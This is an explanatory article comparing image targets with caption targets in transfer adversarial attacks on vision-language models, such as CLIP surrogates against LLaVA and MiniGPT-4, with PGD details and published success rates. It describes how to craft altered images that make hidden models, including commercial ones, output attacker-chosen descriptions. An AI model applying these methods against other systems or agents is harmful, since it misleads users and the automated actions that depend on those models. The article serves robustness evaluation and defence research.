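# Image targets and caption targets in transfer attacks on vision-language models

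## How an image altered on one model can mislead another

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image, usually with a question, and produces text about it, such as a caption or an answer. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered to make such a model give a wrong answer, with changes so slight that a person notices little or nothing. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the alteration on a model whose inner workings are public, then shows the altered image to another model whose inner workings are hidden. The public model is often CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns both images and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which can be compared to measure how well an image and a sentence match.

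CLIP embeds both images and text, so an attacker can specify the desired wrong answer as a picture or a caption, then alter the image to move its embedding toward that target's embedding. Experiments comparing the two have mostly found that pictures work better as targets, which is unexpected because CLIP is trained to match images with captions.

This matters to people who evaluate and defend models because many of these systems now act on what an image appears to show. A web agent that works from screenshots may click, pay or send a message, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong action. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) warned that attackers might bypass safety checks, inject malicious code or operate robots without authorisation by using altered images against models deployed as plugins. In one of their demonstrations,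 the chat model MiniGPT-4 described an altered picture in line with the attackers' chosen sentence, about a robot playing in a field, and the error persisted when the user asked further questions. That demonstration also relied on repeated queries to MiniGPT-4. The researchers fed image files directly to the models and left physical-world attacks through a camera to future work.

### Small changes to many pixels

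A digital colour image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that hardly perceptible changes to these numbers could make an image classifier assign the wrong label. They called these altered images "adversarial examples". In one set of altered photographs, the classifier AlexNet labelled every picture an ostrich. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left a network correct about half the time, while tailored changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

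Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this weakness mainly to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear function, many tiny changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large one. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for vision-language models, has 150,528 values, and an attacker can change all of them at once.

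To keep experiments comparable, researchers limit how much any single pixel value may change. If the limit is 8, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Formally, every pixel must satisfy |x′ − x| ≤ ε, where x is its value in the original image, x′ is its value in the adversarial image, and ε is the limit. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ constraint and often write the limit as a fraction, such as 8/255. Zhao and colleagues used 8 by default and also tried 2, 4, 16 and 64. As the limit grew, the image visibly deteriorated, while the effect on the answer levelled off. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 8 for transfer between versions of CLIP and 16 for transfer between CLIP and models with a different vision encoder. Success rates at 8 and 16 are therefore not directly comparable, even if both papers describe the change as small.

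Attackers usually find the change with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues proposed as a general test of robustness in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). At each step, the computer calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would serve the attacker's objective, and moves the value a fixed distance in that direction. It then brings any value that exceeds the limit back within it (the "projection") before starting the next step. Zhao and colleagues used 100 steps per image in their transfer attacks.

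### Surrogates, victims and targets

PGD needs the model's internal weights to work out how to change the image. An attacker who can't access the weights of a hidden model, called the victim, computes the image on a public substitute, called the surrogate. The attack transfers if that image also changes the victim's answer in the way the attacker intended.

An image altered to mislead one model can also mislead another, though it isn't obvious why, since the two may differ in design and training data. Szegedy and colleagues observed this in early work on adversarial images. Among six small digit classifiers, a network misclassified between 2% and 87% of the adversarial images made for another, depending on the pair. Some images also misled networks trained on entirely separate data.

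How well an attack transfers depends heavily on what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack needs only a wrong answer from the victim, while a targeted attack needs the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested both on five classifiers for everyday photographs, starting from 100 pictures all five labelled correctly. Untargeted changes computed on one classifier left another labelling only 5% to 39% of the pictures correctly. Targeted changes computed on one classifier almost never made another give the chosen label, but a large proportion of targeted images did transfer when the changes were computed on several classifiers at once. These early tests also distorted the pictures more than present limits permit. The untargeted images differed from the originals by a root-mean-square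 average of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, and under a limit of 8 that average cannot exceed 8.

The reasons for transfer are only partly understood. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the same linearity that makes a single network vulnerable. In the larger classifiers of the 2016 study, however, the directions that most affected one model were close to perpendicular to those that most affected another, although the boundaries between categories were closely aligned across models. This alignment offers a partial explanation, because an image that has moved far enough across a boundary in one model has a fair chance of having crossed a similar boundary in another.

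Zhao and colleagues set out what an attacker on a vision-language model knows, wants and can do, and most later comparisons of image and caption targets assume something similar. The attacker knows the surrogate's weights but not the victim's, and wants the victim to give a specific response. The attacker can change the image within the per-pixel limit but cannot change the user's question, which by default was "what is the content of this image?". The study used open models as victims so that others could repeat the tests, but treated them as if only their answers were visible. An attacker who can also send the victim many trial images can refine the image further, but that is a separate technique, and its gains should not count in favour of either kind of target.

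Unlike a classifier, a chat model answers in free text rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. It might answer "a dog", "a puppy on a lawn" or "a brown animal near the water", and researchers have to decide which of these count as a hit.

### How CLIP learns to compare pictures with captions

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder for pictures and a text encoder for sentences. Each returns a single vector, the global embedding, that summarises the whole input. Many versions of CLIP use a vision transformer as the image encoder, which cuts the picture into small squares and processes them as a sequence. *Attentive Mask CLIP* (2022) explains that in this design, an extra element called the class token represents the whole picture, and a marker after the last word represents the whole sentence. CLIP then projects the vectors for both into a shared space, where every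 vector has the same number of entries, and scales each vector to length one.

To compare two embeddings, CLIP uses cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. CLIP's vectors all have length one, so the denominator is 1 and the value is just the sum of the products of matching entries.

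The encoders learn this common space from examples. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text, and trained both encoders together on batches of these pairs. Suppose a batch holds three captioned pictures, of a boat, a dog and a bicycle. CLIP computes nine similarities, one for every combination of picture and caption. Training adjusts the encoders to raise the similarities of the three true pairs and lower the other six. With N pairs, there are N true combinations and N² − N false ones. The real task was much harder than this example, because CLIP was trained to predict which of 32,768 text snippets belonged to a given picture, according to OpenAI's web page *CLIP*.

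For picture number i, the quantity that training reduces is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, multiplied by a scale factor that CLIP also learns. The result is small if the true caption scores well above all the other captions in the batch. A matching term compares each caption with all the pictures, and the full loss is the average of the two.

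This loss compares pictures only with captions, never with other pictures, and it never compares captions with each other. Two photographs of dogs may well receive similar embeddings, but only indirectly, because training pulled both toward similar captions. The loss also doesn't require any absolute level of similarity between a picture and its caption, only that the picture be more similar to its own caption than to the others. In practice, image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap.

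### From pixels to an answer

CLIP can match a picture with a sentence but cannot hold a conversation about the picture. To build a model that can, developers commonly connect a vision encoder to a large language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this with LLaVA, an open chat model that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents as a minimal template for the design.

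LLaVA's vision encoder is a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14, which divides the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 16 by 16 grid, and the encoder produces one vector, called a patch token, for each of the 256 squares. A connector then converts each patch token into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. In the original LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix W, so that H = W · Z, where Z stands for the patch tokens and H for the converted ones. *From Pixels to Prompts* describes the connector as a small neural network. The language model receives the converted tokens and the user's question, and writes its answer one piece of text at a time.

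An error in the encoder's output passes through the connector to the language model. Mei and colleagues proved that, when the connector is a single matrix W, the change that reaches the language model is at least as large as the change in the patch tokens multiplied by the smallest singular value of W (a measure of how far the matrix can shrink a vector). If that value is above zero, the connector cannot filter the change out. However, this does not guarantee that the language model will give the particular answer a targeted attack needs.

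How developers train such a model also matters to an attacker. Liu, Li and their co-authors first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned pictures, and then the connector and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and responses for the chatbot version. They left the CLIP encoder unchanged in both stages. An attacker who uses the same version of CLIP as a surrogate therefore has an exact copy of the victim's first component, even without access to the rest. The attacker can't be sure of this with a closed commercial model, because its developer may have used a different encoder or trained the encoder further. Zhao and colleagues noted that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and the victim are.

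### A boat that should become a dog

Suppose an attacker wants an unseen chat model to describe a photograph of a boat as a photograph of a dog, and uses CLIP as the surrogate. With an image target, the attacker passes a photograph of a dog through CLIP's image encoder and stores the embedding. With a caption target, the attacker passes the sentence "a photo of a dog" through the text encoder and stores that embedding instead. The two attacks differ only in the stored embedding. In both, PGD alters the boat photograph, within the same per-pixel limit, to raise the cosine similarity between the photograph's embedding and the stored one.

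An image altered to match a caption on CLIP may not change the answer of a victim built like LLaVA, which does not contain CLIP's text encoder. The victim's language model takes in patch tokens, and throughout training those tokens came from pictures. An altered picture of a boat can score very high against a caption about a dog on the surrogate and still produce patch tokens unlike those of any photograph of a dog. On CLIP alone, the caption looks like the better target because it is easier to find than a suitable picture, it states the desired answer directly, and CLIP's training optimised the similarity between pictures and captions. An image target relies on comparing two pictures, which CLIP's training never did.

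## The two objectives and the 2023 experiment that compared them

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of target on six open models. Both attacks started from the same sentence, the description of the image that the victim model was supposed to output. In one attack CLIP received the sentence as text, and in the other it received a picture that an image generator had made from the sentence.

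### The objectives as formulas

Let x be the original image, x′ the adversarial image and c the target caption. The surrogate supplies an image encoder f and a text encoder g. With a caption target, the attacker looks for the x′ that makes

f(x′) · g(c)

as large as possible, while keeping every pixel value within ε of the original. The dot stands for the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity here because the researchers scaled every embedding to length one. They named the objective MF-it, for "matching image-text features".

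An image target needs one more component, a text-to-image generator h, which is a model such as Stable Diffusion that draws a picture from a written description. The picture drawn from the caption is h(c), and its embedding is f(h(c)). The attacker now maximises

f(x′) · f(h(c))

under the same limit on each pixel. This is MF-ii, for "matching image-image features".

The attacker computes the target embedding, g(c) or f(h(c)), once before PGD starts, and the search then runs the same way for both. With CLIP ViT-B/32 as the surrogate, one adversarial image took 0.592 seconds on average with an image target and 0.588 seconds with a caption target, presumably not counting the time needed to generate the target image. So if one attack transfers better, the cause is the position of the target embedding, not a longer or more elaborate search.

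The two formulas differ in what the attacker needs. A caption target requires a text encoder that shares an embedding space with the image encoder, as CLIP's does. An image target uses only f once the picture exists, so an image encoder without a text encoder is enough. The attacker doesn't need the generator's weights either, because PGD changes x′ but not h(c), so a commercial service such as Midjourney can draw the picture.

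### What the generator contributes

An attacker who wants a victim model to output "a dog" can easily find a photograph of a dog. Zhao and colleagues used full sentences as targets, and a suitable photograph for an arbitrary sentence is much harder to find. One of their illustrations uses the target "A sea otter with a pearl earring". A text-to-image generator can generate a matching image, so attackers can use image targets for almost any sentence.

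The generator also limits the attack. The researchers noted in their conference slides that the performance of image targets is "limited by the targeted images". If the generator draws the otter but leaves out the earring, the attack pulls the image toward an otter without an earring, and more PGD steps will not add it. In the published illustration, which also used a later stage of repeated queries to the victim, the final answer described a painting of a sea otter in a colourful hoodie but did not mention the earring. The example doesn't show at which stage the earring was lost.

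The paper's appendix reports that real photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned images, made about as good targets as generated pictures. This suggests that the generated pictures didn't work well because of some peculiarity of generated images. The appendix gives no figures, so the size of any difference is unknown.

### How the experiment worked

The original images came from the validation set of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each one, the researchers picked a random caption from MS-COCO, usually a complete sentence, and used Stable Diffusion to generate a matching target image. Random pairing meant that the target was normally unrelated to the original and that the researchers couldn't choose easy pairs. Both attacks had a per-pixel limit of 8 and ran for 100 steps. The victim models then received the altered images with the neutral question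 about the image's content.

The six victims differ a good deal in design and size:

- BLIP, the smallest at 224 million parameters, is a captioning model trained on image-text pairs from noisy sources.
- UniDiffuser (1.4 billion) works in both directions, producing captions from pictures and pictures from captions.
- Img2Prompt (1.7 billion as tested) converts an image into prompts from which a separate language model answers questions.
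- BLIP-2 (3.7 billion) connects an image encoder to the language model T5 through a component called a querying transformer.
- LLaVA (13.3 billion) and MiniGPT-4 (14.1 billion) are chat models built on the language model Vicuna-13B.

All six predate the middle of 2023, so the results describe an early generation of vision-language models.

### Caption targets win on the surrogate

The researchers first measured how well each attack worked on the surrogate itself, using 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They used an image-to-text CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity between an image and the target caption. They also scored the unaltered photographs as a floor and the generated target pictures for comparison. They tested two versions of CLIP and the encoders of BLIP and BLIP-2 as surrogates.

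| Surrogate | Original photograph | Picture generated from the caption | Altered image, image target | Altered image, caption target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |

On CLIP ViT-B/32, an unrelated photograph scored 0.142 against the target caption, and a picture generated from that caption scored 0.313. After the image-target attack, the photograph scored 0.302, closing about 94% of the gap, even though the attack's objective never used the caption's embedding. The photograph's score rose because the attack had moved its embedding close to that of a picture matching the caption.

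The caption-target attack reached a cosine similarity of 0.570 with the caption. Expressed as angles, the unrelated photograph was about 82 degrees from the caption, the generated picture and the image-target result were both about 72, and the caption-target result was about 55. The same order holds for the other three surrogates in the table. An attacker who had only these figures would choose the caption target.

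CLIP gave the altered images a score of 0.570, far above its scores for pictures that really did depict the target. A photograph of a boat, altered by at most 8 units per pixel, can hardly show a dog more clearly than a picture of a dog does, so a better likeness cannot fully explain the high score. Another model may not respond in the same way to the changes that raised it.

### Image targets win on the victims

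For the transfer test, Zhao and colleagues compared the victim's written answer with the target caption, using the text encoders of five versions of CLIP, and averaged the five results. These text-to-text CLIP scores are not comparable with those in the table above. The measure has several weaknesses, one of which is that even the answers to unaltered photographs averaged between 0.388 and 0.461 against unrelated captions. The useful figure is therefore the gain, which is the score after the attack minus the score for the unaltered image. MiniGPT-4, for example, scored 0.417 on unaltered images, 0.522 with image targets and 0.443 with caption targets, so the gains were 0.105 and 0.026.

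| Victim | Gain with image target | Gain with caption target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.305 | 0.033 | 0.272 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.044 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.105 | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.091 | 0.031 | 0.060 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| LLaVA | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

Image targets had the higher average score on all six victims, reversing the ranking from the surrogate. They also led in 28 of the 30 pairings of a victim with a scoring encoder. Both exceptions were on LLaVA, where caption targets led by 0.441 to 0.440 with the CLIP RN101 text encoder and by 0.452 to 0.450 with the ViT-B/32 text encoder.

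The image target's advantage varies so much across the six models that an average would be misleading. Its gain was about nine times the caption target's on BLIP and about four times on MiniGPT-4, but only 17% larger on UniDiffuser. The caption target worked well on UniDiffuser, which accounts for 70% of that target's total gain across the six models. This is probably because of how UniDiffuser takes in images.

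The differences on Img2Prompt and LLaVA are also small, but neither attack achieved much on these models, so the results provide little evidence about which target is better. The better attack raised LLaVA's average score only from 0.388 to 0.400. The published table gives no error bars, so readers cannot tell whether the differences of 0.003 and 0.006 would appear again in a second run with other images and captions. Both models' scores rose sharply once the researchers added the stage that queries the victim, so the low scores here don't show that the models are robust.

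Mismatched encoders may partly explain the small gains on LLaVA, which uses ViT-L/14. The paper describes the surrogates for the transfer test only as encoders "such as CLIP", and its diagram of the method gives ViT-B/32 as the example. If the attackers computed the images on ViT-B/32, the experiment does not show how the two targets would have compared on LLaVA's own encoder.

The researchers also did not report how the victims' answers score when the input is the generated target picture itself. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether BLIP's 0.755 with image targets is close to the best an attacker could achieve or well below it.

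### Two identical rows

The caption-target results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are the same in every column. The five scoring encoders give both models 0.492, 0.474, 0.520, 0.546 and 0.384, with an average of 0.483. The models have different numbers of parameters and take images of different sizes (384 pixels across for BLIP, 224 for BLIP-2). Their average scores differ slightly on unaltered images (0.450 and 0.452) and widely with image targets (0.755 and 0.543).

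Five results that agree to the third decimal place are unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone may have copied one row over the other while preparing the table. This remains a suspicion, because the version published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference has the same figures as the revised preprint of October 2023, and the researchers' project page carries no correction. It is also unclear which row would be wrong, since the two models score so similarly on unaltered images that the figures are plausible for either.

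The question matters most for BLIP, which shows by far the largest advantage for image targets. If the row belongs to BLIP-2, the result for caption targets on BLIP is unknown, and the difference of 0.272 has no basis. If it belongs to BLIP, that difference is valid and the one for BLIP-2 has no basis. The other four victim models are unaffected, and image targets did better on average against all of them. Of those four, only MiniGPT-4 shows a gap that is large in proportion to the gains, so it is the safest single piece of evidence in the table for a substantial advantage.

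### Two conjectures about the cause

Zhao and colleagues called the weak transfer of caption targets surprising and wrote that it "suggests overfitting" to the similarity between image and text. Overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here, the adversarial image is fitted to the surrogate, which takes the place of the training examples. Over 100 steps, PGD may add details to the image that raise the caption score on one version of CLIP but have no effect on other models.

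The surrogate results fit this account, since the attack with the higher score on CLIP had the lower scores on the victims. But the results would look the same if caption embeddings were poor targets for some other reason, even for an attack that stopped early. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by saving the altered image at several points during the search and testing each version on the victim. If overfitting is the cause, the victim's answers should move toward the target at first, then drift away while the surrogate score keeps rising. The comparison used 100 steps throughout and doesn't include this test. A simple overfitting account also has trouble explaining the UniDiffuser result, because details peculiar to the surrogate should not have worked there either, unless the two models share a component.

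Zhao and colleagues made the other conjecture earlier in the paper, as a reason for trying image targets. Citing recent research, they suggested that vision-language models may treat a caption as a "bag of words", an unordered collection, without regard to which word goes with which. A common test pairs a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle with two captions: "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "an orange triangle and a blue square". A model that binds colours to shapes should rate the correct caption as clearly more similar to the picture. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reproduced earlier results showing that CLIP treats concepts as an unordered collection when it compares images with text. The finding does not extend to comparisons within one modality, such as one picture with another.

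That later result supports the premise of the conjecture, and the weakness it found would favour image targets, which rely on a comparison between two pictures. It does not establish that the weakness causes the poor transfer. If word order were the main problem, a caption-target attack should still get the right objects into the answer and confuse only their colours or positions. For example, a victim model that should report an orange square and a blue triangle might report a blue square and an orange triangle. That answer shares nearly all its words with the target and would presumably score much higher than an answer about something unrelated. On MiniGPT-4, caption targets raised the score by only 0.026, so the answers seem more likely to have barely changed than to have had the right words in the wrong order. A direct test would compare single-object targets, which leave little to mix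 up, with targets that depend on who does what to whom. The 2023 experiment drew its captions at random and did not sort them this way.

The paper tries two ways of seeing what the attack does to an image. First, the researchers amplified the pixel changes tenfold and had UniDiffuser caption them. Neither the changes nor the captions contained any trace of the target. Second, they applied GradCAM, which estimates which regions of an image matter most for a given question, to Img2Prompt. The original image showed a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, and the target was a black and white bird in snow. When the question was what the teddy bear was playing, GradCAM highlighted the skateboard in the original image but irrelevant background in the altered one. When the question was the target sentence, the highlighted regions of the altered image resembled those of the generated bird picture.

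This fits the idea that an altered image can take on some of the internal structure of its target picture, though the researchers cautioned that GradCAM has known limitations. They did not show a caption-target image next to it. Comparing two versions of the same photograph, one altered toward the caption and the other toward the picture, would have given more evidence about why one transfers better than the other.

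## Later comparisons and how scoring affects them

At least four later papers tested image targets and caption targets on the same victim models, usually as baselines for a new attack. Image targets did better in most of these comparisons, often by a wide margin, but one paper found almost no difference, and caption targets did better in a few cases. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide whether an answer counts as a hit.

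### When the surrogate is the victim's own encoder

Developers often disclose which vision encoder a chat model contains, so an attacker can use the same encoder as the surrogate. In *InstructTA*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of target this way on six open models, altering 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a per-pixel limit of 8 and 100 PGD steps. GPT-4V, a commercial chat model, wrote the target sentences by answering questions about MS-COCO pictures, and Stable Diffusion drew a target picture from each sentence. GPT-4 then judged, yes or no, whether the victim's answer and the target sentence described the same objects. The CLIP scores in the table compare the same two texts.

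| Victim | CLIP score, caption target | CLIP score, image target | Judged success, caption target | Judged success, image target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.559 | 0.560 | 40.1% | 41.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.665 | 0.654 | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.606 | 0.615 | 12.1% | 12.8% |
| CogVLM | 0.505 | 0.512 | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.421 | 0.406 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Otter | 0.372 | 0.362 | 1.7% | 1.8% |

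Across the six victims, caption targets succeeded in 861 of 6,000 attempts and image targets in 856. Caption targets had more successes on InstructBLIP, CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5, and image targets had more on the other three, but chance could explain each gap. On BLIP-2, for example, image targets had 13 more successes, which is less than the standard error of about 15 for a count near 400 in 1,000. When the researchers shuffled the questions among the target sentences and repeated the BLIP-2 test, each kind of target succeeded 419 times.

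Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, found a clear advantage for image targets with the same limit, number of steps and number of photographs. Their target sentences were ordinary MS-COCO captions, and they asked every victim the same question about the image's content. The paper gives settings for ViT-B/32, ViT-L and ViT-G surrogates, the three kinds of encoder that its victims contain, so the researchers probably matched each surrogate to its victim too. GPT-4 was again the judge.

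| Victim | Judged success, caption target | Judged success, image target | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 48.2% | 72.1% | 23.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6% | 82.8% | 12.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 73.7% | 84.0% | 10.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.0% | 81.0% | 9.0 |
| LLaVA | 27.6% | 61.0% | 33.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 4.1% | 15.6% | 11.5 |

With 1,000 photographs per victim, sampling error cannot account for differences this large. The image targets' advantage also did not come from distorting the photographs more. Their signal-to-noise ratio was 34.28 decibels, against 33.98 for caption targets, and a higher ratio means the altered image is closer to the original.

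The gap was widest on LLaVA, where the 2023 experiment had found almost nothing. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani et al., 2023) reported a still wider gap on LLaVA. When the attack used LLaVA's own encoder, caption targets succeeded in under 1% of trials and image targets in about 85%. A matching encoder doesn't guarantee such a gap, however. The *InstructTA* test on LLaVA-1.5 also used the victim's own encoder, and neither target reached a 2% success rate.

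Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, ran the comparison on a different kind of system. Their surrogate was ImageBind, which embeds images, text and sound in one shared space. The victims were PandaGPT, which writes text from an ImageBind embedding, and BindDiffusion, which generates a new picture from one. They called their image-target attack CrossFire and compared it with an earlier caption-target attack. They took 100 pictures from each of four collections, ran up to 3,000 steps, and used the target "A huge tiger" in nearly every test. At a limit of 8, "tiger" appeared in 42% to 47% of the texts with caption targets and in 74% to 87% with image targets.

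The two attacks also handled embedding length differently, but this explains little of the gap in their success rates. On ImageNet pictures, CrossFire succeeded for 79% of texts with its normalisation step and 71% without it, compared with 42% for the baseline.

The ImageNet results also give evidence about why caption targets fail. With a limit of 32, the caption-target attack brought the altered images to a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the caption, yet only 51% of the texts mentioned a tiger. With a limit of 4, the image-target attack reached a similarity of only 0.77 with its target picture, but 72% of the texts mentioned a tiger. The caption-target images were already very close to their target on the surrogate, so a longer search would not have helped much. As an explanation, Dou and colleagues gave the example of a real tiger photograph that had a similarity of 0.67 with the generated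 tiger picture but only 0.29 with the caption.

A single animal is an easy target, though. When the target was "A dog is playing ball" and the text had to mention both the dog and the ball, success at a limit of 8 fell to 2% for caption targets and 9% for image targets.

### When the victim uses a different encoder

Dou and colleagues also computed the images on ImageBind and tested them on victim models that used OpenCLIP as their encoder, again with ImageNet pictures and a limit of 8. Caption targets succeeded in 33% of texts and image targets in 72%, a gap about as large as before.

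*Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate for every victim, with a perturbation limit of 8 and 100 steps. The original images came from ImageNet and the target sentences from MS-COCO. The victims were two captioning models, ViECap and SmallCap, along with UniDiffuser and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The supplement adds the commercial model GPT-4o.

A language model scored each answer 1 if it matched the target, 0 if it still described the original, and 0.5 if it matched neither. The paper's attack success rate is the average of these scores, so two answers that match neither add as much as one that matches the target.

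The paper also reports the share of answers that scored either 1 or 0.5, which makes it possible to separate the two. Let s be the share of full successes and h the share of answers that matched neither text. The published success rate is then s + h/2 and the published share of fooled answers is s + h, which gives

s = 2 × (success rate) − (share fooled)

For ViECap with a caption target, the success rate is 69.3% and the share fooled is 79.9%, so full successes come to 58.7%.

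| Victim | Published rate, caption target | Published rate, image target | Full successes, caption target | Full successes, image target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 69.3% | 76.6% | 58.7% | 67.4% |
| SmallCap | 22.1% | 47.1% | 17.4% | 42.0% |
| UniDiffuser | 80.2% | 90.0% | 64.6% | 81.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3.0% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.7% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

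The last two columns assume that the published rates follow the paper's definition. The LLaVA and GPT-4o rows support this assumption. Each published rate in those rows is only slightly more than half the share fooled, which is what the definition would give if nearly all the points came from answers that matched neither text. Because the published figures are rounded, each recalculated value is uncertain by about 0.15 percentage points.

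Image targets clearly outperformed caption targets on the three smaller models, with more than double the caption target's rate on SmallCap. On LLaVA and GPT-4o, both attacks almost always failed to produce the target. The caption target's published lead on the 7B model, 3.0% to 2.6%, disappears when half points are not counted.

The supplement also reports how much each attack reduced LLaVA-13B's accuracy on tasks with known answers. On image classification, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 58.9% with caption targets and to 41.7% with image targets. On questions about text in pictures, it fell from 67% to 55% with caption targets and to 42% with image targets. Image targets reduced accuracy more on both tasks, but any wrong answer lowers accuracy, so these figures don't measure whether the model described the target.

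They are also hard to reconcile with the judge's results, which counted only 5.0% and 6.9% of the same model's answers as fooled. A classification test can mark an answer wrong for naming the wrong breed of dog, while a judge comparing two descriptions may accept it as close to the original. That may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

### How far the results reach closed models

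Among these papers, only *Chain of Attack* tested both targets on a closed commercial model, and it found almost no difference between them. GPT-4o's answers to caption-target images had an average text-to-text CLIP score of 0.442 against the target sentence, slightly below the 0.443 for unaltered images. Image targets raised the score only to 0.448. The table with these results needs checking, because its row for the researchers' own attack has the same six CLIP scores as the LLaVA-7B row in the main paper.

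*SGHA-Attack* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 on 100 image-caption pairs, using three CLIP encoders together as the surrogate. It included the plain image target but not the plain caption target. The image target never produced the desired description on any of the three models, at a limit of 8 or at a limit of 16 with 300 steps, so a caption target could not have done worse.

More elaborate attacks succeed on closed models, and some use image targets because of the 2023 result. Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) cited that result in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* when they chose to match images with images. Their attack uses an image generator to alter the photograph, without the usual per-pixel limit. On 100 images, it succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-4V, 17% on Gemini, 26% on Copilot and 58% on ERNIE Bot. These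 results do not include a caption-target version, so they show that an image target can work on closed models but not that it works better than a caption.

Developers have since replaced all of these commercial models. The claim that image targets have an advantage against current closed models is therefore an extrapolation from open models, most of them released in 2023 or 2024.

### CLIP scores start well above zero

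In the 2023 experiment, the floor, meaning the average score of answers to unaltered photographs, was 0.39 to 0.46. Later papers reported both lower and higher floors. *SGHA-Attack* reported 0.291 on LLaVA-NeXT to 0.448 on BLIP-2, and Guo and colleagues, who used only the ViT-B/32 text encoder, reported 0.477 to 0.529. Changing the encoder alone can shift the floor considerably. In *SGHA-Attack*, UniDiffuser's floor was 0.469 with ViT-B/32 and 0.322 with ViT-L/14.

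This makes it misleading to compare raw scores across victim models. With image targets, LLaVA-NeXT's answers scored 0.392 on average, below the 0.422 for UniDiffuser's answers to unaltered images. Yet the judge found the target in 15.6% of the LLaVA-NeXT answers and in none of the UniDiffuser ones.

Small differences in score may also be noise. Guo and colleagues ran each experiment three times and found standard deviations between about 0.001 and 0.011. The 2023 gaps between the two targets on LLaVA and Img2Prompt fall within that range.

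Even a reliable difference in CLIP score may not mean a difference in success. In the *InstructTA* results, caption targets scored 0.665 on InstructBLIP and 0.559 on BLIP-2, but the judge counted 233 successes on InstructBLIP and 401 on BLIP-2. On ViECap, caption targets had the higher CLIP score, 0.770 to 0.754, but image targets had the higher judged success rate, 76.6% to 69.3%. An average can rise because many answers move slightly toward the target or because a smaller number come to match it almost exactly, and only the second change produces many successes.

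Researchers sometimes use the same version of CLIP to make the attack and to score it. *Chain of Attack* used ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and included its text encoder among the five that scored the answers. Guo and colleagues scored with ViT-B/32, one of their four surrogates. If an attack exploits a peculiarity of one encoder, scores from that encoder might be too high.

The *Chain of Attack* figures show no sign of this on UniDiffuser. Image targets beat caption targets there by 0.043 when scored with ViT-B/16, and by 0.026 to 0.056 with the other four encoders. The risk is limited because the scoring encoder processes the victim's text, not the altered image. It would be much greater with an image-to-text CLIP score, which measures the same quantity that a caption-target attack maximises.

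### Keywords depend on where they come from

Keyword matching avoids the floor because an answer either contains the word or doesn't. In the CrossFire experiments, no text generated from an unaltered image mentioned a tiger. But the test ignores everything else in the answer, including whether it describes the tiger as huge, and would count "there is no tiger here" as a match.

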